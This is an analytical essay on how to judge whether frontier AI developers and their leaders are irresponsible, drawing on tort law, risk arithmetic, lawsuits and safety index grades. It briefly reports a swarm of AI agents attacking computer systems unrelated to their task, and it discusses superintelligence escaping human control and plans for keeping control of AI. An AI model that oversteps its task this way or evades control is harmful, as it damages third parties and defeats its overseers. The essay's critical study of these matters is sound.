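# Criteria for Judging AI Developers and Their Leaders Irresponsible

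## What the charge of irresponsibility asserts

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Critics often call such a company, or its chief executive, irresponsible or reckless. The complaint may concern hurried testing, a withdrawn safety promise, or a power plant. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026), an attorney for the plaintiffs in a suit over gas turbines wanted xAI to answer for its "reckless, unlawful actions". Recklessness and unlawfulness need different proof, and either accusation could be true without the other.

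Five US-owned companies appear on most lists of frontier AI developers: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (owner of Facebook), and Elon Musk's xAI (maker of Grok), which SpaceX bought in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades developers on safety, covers these five along with Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France.

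Anyone who calls an AI developer or its leader irresponsible is making five claims: that the developer or leader had control over some conduct, that the conduct created a risk or caused harm, that a standard of care applied to it, that it fell below that standard, and that there is no adequate excuse. If any of these is false, the charge fails. Critics and defenders often fail to address each other's arguments because they are disputing different claims.

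The charge of irresponsibility asserts that the developer had control, an element that is easy to overlook. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a developer's model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a wrong diagnosis then harms a patient. Although the developer built the model, Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would blame the developer unless it had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

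The most familiar excuse is ignorance. According to *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*, it is plausible to excuse people who did not know, and could not have known, that their actions would turn out badly. The second condition matters most, because a developer that never ran a test can hardly plead that it did not know the result. In practice, developers seem to use a different defence. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had answered a suit over a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The companies argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, so the dispute is mostly over what counts as reasonable.

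### Negligence and recklessness

Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable actor would take, whether or not the actor noticed the risk. Recklessness is knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. The standard wording is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for US states to adapt. Under that section, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person "should be aware" of such a risk but fails to perceive it. For criminal purposes, the lapse must be a gross deviation from proper conduct, but ordinary carelessness is enough when someone sues a company for damages. The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations, so both words can apply to a company.

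"Unjustifiable" matters as much as "consciously". A surgeon who operates knowing that the patient will probably die should not be called reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance. The official who drafted the Code used surgery to show that a proper purpose can justify even a substantial risk, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes him on this point. Defenders of AI developers reason in the same way when they point to the diseases that AI might cure. The analogy is imperfect because the surgeon's patient normally consents and stands to gain, while a developer's risks fall largely on strangers. Still, it is the right kind of argument, and a critic who shows that a company knew of a grave risk must also show that the risk was unjustifiable to establish recklessness.

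The knowledge condition also makes the charge easier to support against a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes its findings than against one that never looked, because the first leaves a record that it knew of the danger. In civil law, Ramakrishnan notes, evidence of awareness opens a company to punitive damages, which gives it a reason not to investigate. *Opaque Recklessness* (Ferzan, 2001) discusses people who knowingly do something risky but never think through the particular harms they are risking. They fall outside the Code's definition of recklessness, though "negligent" seems too mild for them. An example would be an executive who has a general sense that a release is dangerous and takes care not to ask how.

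### Hand's test and where it falters

For negligence there is a rough formula. Judge Learned Hand stated it in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an appeal over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, ran against a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat if anyone aboard had noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

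*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, that a bargee must go ashore at times, and that this one had made up a story instead of giving an excuse. The barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

In an invented example, a developer could delay a release for a month of extra tests, at a cost of $20 million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw which the tests would catch and which would otherwise do $3 billion of damage. Under the formula, skipping the tests is negligent because *P* × *L* is $30 million, more than the tests cost. If the flaw could do only $1 billion of damage, *P* × *L* would be $10 million, and skipping the tests would be reasonable.

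Now suppose the flaw could cause a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The tests are worth paying for if the chance of the flaw is above 4 in 10 million. The company's critics put the chance at 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $50 billion, which would make the company grossly negligent. Its engineers put it at 1 in a billion, an expected loss of $50,000, which would make the tests a waste of money. There is no series of past catastrophes to show which estimate is right, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whose estimate of *P* one believes.

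Very small estimates deserve particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the expert's argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They take an argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, then assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate. In the invented case, this raises the expected loss from $50,000 to about $50 million and makes skipping the tests negligent, although the two one-in-a-thousand figures are also guesses.

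The size of the loss, *L*, is no more certain. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines the lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole that would consume the planet. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Physicists had written of "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which is consistent with either probability. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions when the values are finite. The judge and scholar Richard Posner had valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion and concluded that an earlier American collider would leave the world $100 million worse off. Johnson raised Posner's guess at the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of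 a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

Safety spending that is worthwhile for the public can also be a loss for the company when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in harm. Safety measures costing $50 million would reduce the chance of disaster to 0.5 per cent, and measures costing $200 million would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The extra $150 million would therefore prevent $800 million in expected harm. But because the company cannot lose more than it owns, its own expected loss would fall by only $20 million. A developer that considered only its own losses would choose the cheaper measures, and Hand's test would count that as negligence.

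None of this is a reason to ignore the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It also addresses the worry that a large enough imagined disaster, however improbable, would forbid almost anything (Pascal's mugging), and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply seems right as far as it goes. If a company's own leaders say the risk is high, they can no longer dispute *P* and have to defend themselves by citing the burden of precautions or the purpose that justifies the risk.

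### What "irresponsible" does not mean

Four other complaints accompany the charge of irresponsibility. The first is that a developer is unsafe. Blasting rock with dynamite is unsafe even when the crew is careful. Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law makes the blaster pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions, a rule known as strict liability, and he argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way. Under such a rule, a developer could owe compensation without having been irresponsible.

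Conduct can be unlawful without being irresponsible, or the reverse. A company that files a report a day late because the regulator's website crashed has broken a rule, but nobody would call it irresponsible. Ramakrishnan describes the advance regulation of these models as "anemic", so a developer could skip an obviously sensible test without violating any statute.

Johnson notes that a negligent driver may, by luck, injure no one all day. A careful driver may still hit a child who runs out from behind a van. People tend to judge both drivers by the results, and the same bias affects verdicts on AI companies.

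Insincerity is also distinct from irresponsibility, because a company that promises safety to improve its image may still test its models properly, and a founder who believes the promise may test nothing. The Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, and it treats stated commitments as an unreliable guide to practice. That is a good reason to examine the practice directly, but it does not show that the practice is careless.

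### The problem of many hands

The charge needs an actor, who can be hard to identify inside a company. Suppose a testing team reports that a model passed every test there was time for. A manager shortens this to "passed" in a summary. The product team reads the summary and releases the model to the public. The security team wanted another week, but nobody told it that the launch date had moved. Everyone acts sensibly given what they know, yet the company releases a model that nobody has properly tested. The fault lies in how the company arranged the decision, because it gave no one the job of checking the whole process.

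The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the results. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, uses a stricter definition. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual can.

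How often that strict case occurs is open to dispute. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick". Thompson thinks investigators stop looking for responsible individuals too early. He argues that if only the organisation is to blame, its members are all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps no one person caused all the damage from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but a narrower failure, such as neglecting the usual precautions in drilling the well, may well be traceable to particular people. Executives also cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake if mistakes of that kind are common enough to expect.

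A leader's public acceptance of responsibility shows little, because it need not include an admission of wrongdoing. When Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned over the company's emissions cheating, he accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing, as Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* recounts. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance and making them answerable for the organisation's structure, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. Outsiders can check whether an AI developer has done this. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, complains that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

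### Five standards

Neither the Code's "reasonable person" nor Hand's formula tells an observer what a reasonable AI developer would actually do. Observers fill the gap by comparing the developer's conduct with one of five things:

1. The law, meaning statutes, permits and the general duty of care that courts enforce.
2. Its peers, so that a developer looks careless if it omits precautions that its rivals take.
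3. Older high-risk industries, such as aviation or nuclear power, which have had decades to learn how to manage danger.
4. Its own promises, including the pledges to pause that, by the Future of Life Institute's account, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided.
5. Not building at all, on the principle that Lord Reid applied to cricket in a British case of 1951: if nobody can play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play there.

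The peer comparison is the easiest to make and to defeat. In 1932 Hand's court faulted the owner of tugboats that lacked working radio receivers, which could have picked up storm warnings. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts that the court did so even though going without a receiver was common practice at the time. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the passage to AI developers. The most careful company in a careless industry may therefore still be negligent. A company could also obey the law, outdo its rivals, match the airlines' standards and keep its promises, and still face the objection that nobody should be building these systems yet.

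## Whether building frontier AI is itself irresponsible

The people who press that objection hardest work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's companion website, under the question *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless."

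### The case against every developer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers train a model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, nobody can work out in advance how a new one will behave. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that there is none. Engineers in other fields can learn from accidents, but a superintelligence that escaped human control could kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no team using anything like present methods could build one without a catastrophe. If so, the difference in care between Anthropic and xAI would not change the outcome. The companies are also taking this risk knowingly.

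Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect competition to eliminate the worst companies. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew of flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries.

The argument's weak point is its claim that present methods must fail. Being unable to prove that a model is safe does not show that it will kill people, which needs separate arguments. But recklessness does not require certainty of harm. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be a substantial risk on any reading of the Model Penal Code, so someone who finds Yudkowsky and Soares far too confident could still agree with them that the companies are irresponsible.

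A defender might also reply that today's models are not superintelligent. Critics answer that nobody knows how close the danger is. OpenAI's policy of December 2023 called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that a dangerous ability might appear after a smaller increase. They compare developing AI to crossing a minefield, where a developer should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones it cannot yet detect. They found that most companies attempt the first and almost none attempt the last.

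Collman and his co-authors belong to MIRI but write only for themselves. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as these stood in early 2025, and compared them with practice in older industries:

- Oil companies distinguish known risks, which someone has documented and either signed off or planned to reduce, from unknown ones that the organisation did not expect, even if some employee did. Investigators use accidents and near misses to move risks from the unknown group to the known.
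- Nuclear operators must understand their plant so well, and keep so many backups, that it can often survive several unprecedented failures at once.
- NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would halt.

None of the five AI companies had quantified the risk it was running or the risk it would accept. In its policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, yet it left out the danger of highly persuasive AI because it did not understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding is a reason to assign a wider range of risk and cannot justify leaving the risk out.

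Unlike NASA, which can calculate from its record of launches, an AI company may have to guess at the number. Collman and colleagues accept this, but want companies to publish their figures anyway so that others can challenge them. They suspect that companies avoid doing so because an honest figure would frighten investors and lawmakers.

They also concede that new industries usually take decades to develop good risk management. Carmakers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Society could survive that delay because a car crash kills a limited number of people. The comparison with older industries is therefore good evidence that AI developers fall short of an established standard of care, but it supports a ban on building only if one also accepts that society might not recover from the first serious failure.

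### What the leaders themselves say

Critics can avoid much of this technical dispute by starting from the companies' own statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He argued that the industry must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars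 of damage.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed the appeal within a day (The Irish Times, *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless'*, 2026), so three of the people in charge of the race agreed that it was going too fast.

Building too fast is reckless, and Amodei says that the industry, Anthropic included, needs to slow down. It seems to follow that Anthropic was being reckless when he wrote, and would remain so until it slowed down. Yudkowsky and Soares had already used his words against him in this way. They cite his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for civilisation, and call it disingenuous that he told Congress to think of AI models as powerful machines like cars or airplanes, since nobody would board an airliner with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

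Four nonprofits took the same argument to court in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs quote the leaders' warnings at length and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems.

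The lawsuit's legal claims are narrower than the rhetoric. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking a California law on unfair competition by putting the public's health at risk and disrupting other people's use of their property, including computers. The plaintiffs also say the threat forced them to divert resources from other work. A judge could decide the case on any of these points without settling whether the companies are reckless. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response as of the day after the filing.

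The quotations differ in how much they prove. Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015 and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" from 2014, and a company can learn a lot in a decade. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is quoted only as seeing "many important concerns", which admits little. Amodei's figure is recent and numerical, but it is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and he did not say that all of those cases end in extinction. The complaint also cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal reason to tell investors about even remote dangers, so the warning shows that Anthropic knew a very large loss was possible, but not how likely it thinks one is.

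A deeper difficulty is that 25 per cent is an estimate for the world. It includes the risk from every other developer, and a person can put the total that high while believing that their own company reduces it. In an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is as follows:

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every developer continues | 25% |
| One careful company stops and the others continue | 27% |
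| Every developer stops | 2% |

With these numbers, the careful company lowers the risk by two percentage points by staying, and its leader can acknowledge the 25 per cent risk without contradicting the decision to stay. Yet the developers together add 23 points of risk that would be avoided if they all stopped. To establish that the company is irresponsible, a critic has to show either that the risk without it would be below 25 per cent, rather than 27, or that it is failing to do what it could to get all developers to stop.

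The nonprofits' decision to sue five developers at once matters because, if a judge halted all five, none could argue that the other four would have carried on. Each could still point to developers outside the case, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

### The defence that a careful developer is better than a careless one

Amodei (2026) gives his fullest account of the defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so it matters who the developers are. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, a careful company at the frontier can invent safety methods that others copy, attract talented people who care about safety, and tell the public frankly about the risks. He calls this a "Race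 to the Top" and claims that such a company could leave the world safer than if it did not exist.

He also says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

People often merge this defence with a weaker one, that stopping alone would achieve little. A getaway driver cannot excuse himself by saying that the gang would have found another driver. A doctor has a much better excuse for taking a job in a badly run prison if the prisoners would otherwise get worse treatment. The stronger defence works for AI developers only if their participation similarly leads to better outcomes than their absence would, which is a factual question.

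If having a careful company at the frontier makes AI development safer, we should expect rivals to adopt its precautions and strengthen their safety promises over time. We should also expect the company to sometimes give up money or market position when safety requires it, and to support binding rules that cover itself. It should not set the pace of development, or should at least be able to show that its safety benefits outweigh the harm from speeding development up.

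The evidence so far is mixed. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. By November, according to Amodei, the White House had issued an accord recommending similar steps across the industry. He is also asking for legislation on risk assessment, audits and the speed of development, which would bind his own company. But four leading developers, including Anthropic, have weakened or dropped promises to pause, which is the opposite of what a race to the top should produce. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check such a claim when a company identifies the decision and what it gave up.

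He concedes a "real tension" over speed, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field by being ahead. This is harder to dismiss after his September essay, in which he names Anthropic among the companies where AI has begun to speed up its own development. If a careful company's success pushes less careful rivals to hurry, the figure in the middle row of the table could fall below 25 per cent, and the defence would then count against the company.

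The defence can also become one that no evidence could refute. Defenders can say that the race to the top is working if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, and that the world needs a careful company at the front even more if they do not. To avoid this, defenders should say in advance what would count as failure, such as no major rival adopting a named precaution within three years, or Anthropic dropping one of its own because competitors lacked it.

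Every developer except the least careful can also defend itself by truthfully saying that it is more careful than a competitor. Countries can use the same defence. In a January 2026 essay summarised by Semafor, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A Chinese developer that distrusts American companies could make a similar argument. Being more careful than the worst developer is therefore too low a bar. The company has to show that its presence takes business, talent or influence away from less careful developers, instead of only adding to the competition.

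Even if a company could justify building frontier AI, that would not excuse skipping a test or having poor security. A company that justifies building it on the grounds that it is careful has less excuse than its rivals for being careless.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that a company that thinks it must charge ahead because others are doing so should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei's campaign for a slower pace goes some way towards this, but he does not want the race to end. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The main disagreement is about that optimism. A careful developer moving at a moderate pace may be the best option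 available if AI can be built safely with effort and time, but would only reach the same disaster more slowly if present methods cannot work.

### Conditional offers to slow down

Several developers said in 2026 that they would slow down or pause under certain conditions. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Amodei's September plan has three steps:

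1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did, but the steps that would slow anyone down depend on rivals or governments. Amodei also says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training.

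A condition of this kind can be perfectly reasonable. In the invented example above, a careful company that stopped alone would make the world slightly less safe, so it would be right to offer to stop only if others did. But a careless company that expected the condition to fail could make the same offer at no cost. The offer therefore tells an observer little until someone accepts it, unless its terms are so exact that the company could not easily escape them. Those in Amodei's first essay are loose:

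| Amodei's wording | What a checkable promise would have to state |
|---|---|
| "adequate time" to make models safe | How long, and which test results would end the wait |
| limits on "unchecked AI progress" | How to measure progress, and what counts as a check |
| "critical levels of capability" | Which abilities, and who decides that a model has them |
| global coordination "to the extent this is possible" | What the democracies would do if China refused |

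His November essay begins to address this by proposing, among other principles for legislation, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In a parenthesis, Amodei also makes a more sweeping promise, that if Anthropic ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". He attaches no test to the promise, so the company itself would decide whether that point had been reached, at a time when it might lose everything by stopping.

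The law may also prevent a joint slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users of AI in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, arguing that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users say that a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two months after being sued for agreeing to slow down, all four developers also faced a suit for refusing to stop.

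This gives a company a fair excuse for not signing a private pact with its rivals, but not for failing to slow down on its own or to lobby for a law. Companies can slow down on their own, at least for a while. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

### The charge against those who urge restraint

Some influential people think the irresponsible act is spreading alarm about AI. Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called leaders of AI companies irresponsible for frightening the public, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suspected "ulterior reasons" for the warnings. Huang also dismissed the fears as a distraction with no basis in science. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes a post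 in which President Donald Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) gives his practical reason, which was that the United States must keep its lead over China.

Trump said that a slowdown would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Trump's complaint fits a slowdown by American companies alone, which could let Chinese companies catch up, while the Chinese complaint fits a slowdown by every country, which might preserve the United States' current lead. Amodei wants to avoid letting Chinese companies catch up in this way, and his proposal to maintain limits on exports of advanced chips gives some support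 to the Chinese complaint.

Amodei gives a better reason to object to delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people whom AI could have saved will die in every year of delay.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk. Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year. A slowdown that delayed this benefit by one year would then result in 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would result in about 8 billion, so the slowdown is worth it if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is a few per cent should therefore support the slowdown if they believe an extra year of safety research would remove even a small part of that risk. Someone who agrees with Huang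 that the risk is zero should oppose any delay.

Huang's argument therefore depends almost entirely on his estimate of zero risk, which is a very strong claim. A lack of scientific proof that AI will destroy humanity does not show that it cannot. If there is even a 5 per cent chance that Huang is mistaken, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk is 0.5 per cent. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it removed just 15 per cent of that risk. These numbers are guesses too, but anyone who calls the warnings irresponsible needs a reason to put the risk far lower.

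The suspicion about motives is worth considering. In September the AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the related criticism in the same report that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people. Huang had a motive as well, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Motives are a reason to check what someone says, but they do not make it false. Two useful checks are whether the warnings come with measures that outsiders can verify, such as independent evaluators, and whether those measures also reduce the harms that worry Shoker.

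Raising alarm carelessly would be wrong, and a leader who invented a frightening number to impress investors would deserve Huang's criticism. But if a leader sincerely believes that the risk is grave, silence would be worse, because the people exposed to the risk would be unable to object. Observers who judge companies only by what their leaders admit will be harshest on those with the most candid leaders. The nonprofits' lawsuit also gives leaders a reason to be vague, since Amodei's candour gave the plaintiffs some of their most damaging quotations, while Zuckerberg's vagueness gave them very little.

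## How expert panels grade developers

Outsiders can check every developer against the same list instead of relying on what leaders admit. The *AI Safety Index* attempts to do this. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Competition may reward profit over safety, so the institute hopes that comparable grades will put pressure on companies' reputations and lead them to act more safely.

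### How the reviewers reach a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. They sorted it under 37 indicators, each covering one topic, such as whether a developer pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators belong to six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): which dangerous abilities a developer tests for, and whether outsiders check the tests.
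- **Current harms** (9): scores on standard safety tests, privacy, past incidents and military work.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the developer's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks.
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
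- **Information sharing** (10): openness about models and incidents, and the company's positions on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public, including news reports, company policies and system cards (documents published with a model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards). The institute also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions on topics companies seldom publish information about, such as how much access they give outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

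Seven volunteers then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. Written scales describe what each letter means. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive tests with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment.

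The Future of Life Institute let expert reviewers decide how much each indicator should count within a domain, so that they could emphasise whatever they considered most critical. It concedes that this freedom makes consistent grading harder. It also asked them to apply absolute standards, under which all nine companies could have failed, instead of ranking the companies against one another. This was meant to keep expectations from varying with a company's size or country.

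The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Because every domain counts equally, an indicator matters more in a domain that has fewer of them. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain evenly, each governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each information-sharing indicator 1/60.

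The four indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of these policies. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its ratings, but the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. Similar marks from the two organisations for a company's framework are therefore weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately.

### The Summer 2026 results

| Developer | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
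|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
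| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's written summary differs from its table of grades in two places. The Institute writes that OpenAI earned a C+ overall, but OpenAI scored below the 2.3 required for a C+, so the table's C is right. It also writes that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, which is true but flattering, since the best grade in the table is a D+. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for keeping advanced AI under control, and placed them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers.

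The institute rounds overall grades down, so xAI's score of 0.65 earns an F, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. Suppose three reviewers graded one of xAI's domains. If one of them had given a D instead of an F, the domain score would have risen by 0.33 and the overall score by a sixth of that, to about 0.71, enough for a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how close the panel came to this.

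The letter grade also doesn't show how far apart the failing companies are. xAI's score is nearly twice Mistral's and is closer to Alibaba's than to Mistral's, although Alibaba passed. Rounding down also hurts companies at the top, since Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. An argument about xAI shouldn't depend on whether it got an F or a D- overall. Its F for current harms is more informative, because the reviewers tied it to the sexualised images of real people, including minors, that users made with Grok.

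### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- on current harms and Meta got a D-, but Meta ranks above them overall. Meta scored higher than both on risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. All three failed on existential safety.

Someone who cares mainly about harm that has already happened might reasonably make current harms half of the total and give the other five domains a tenth each. The institute publishes domain results only as letters, but one can still work out roughly what would happen. Let *S* be the sum of a company's six domain scores, which is six times its overall score, and *H* its score for current harms. The new score is

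0.5 × *H* + 0.1 × (*S* − *H*) = 0.4 × *H* + 0.1 × *S*

Meta's *S* is 7.92, and a D- puts *H* between 0.7 and 1.0, so Meta's new score would be between 1.07 and 1.19. Z.ai and Alibaba would each score between 1.20 and 1.33, which would put both ahead of Meta.

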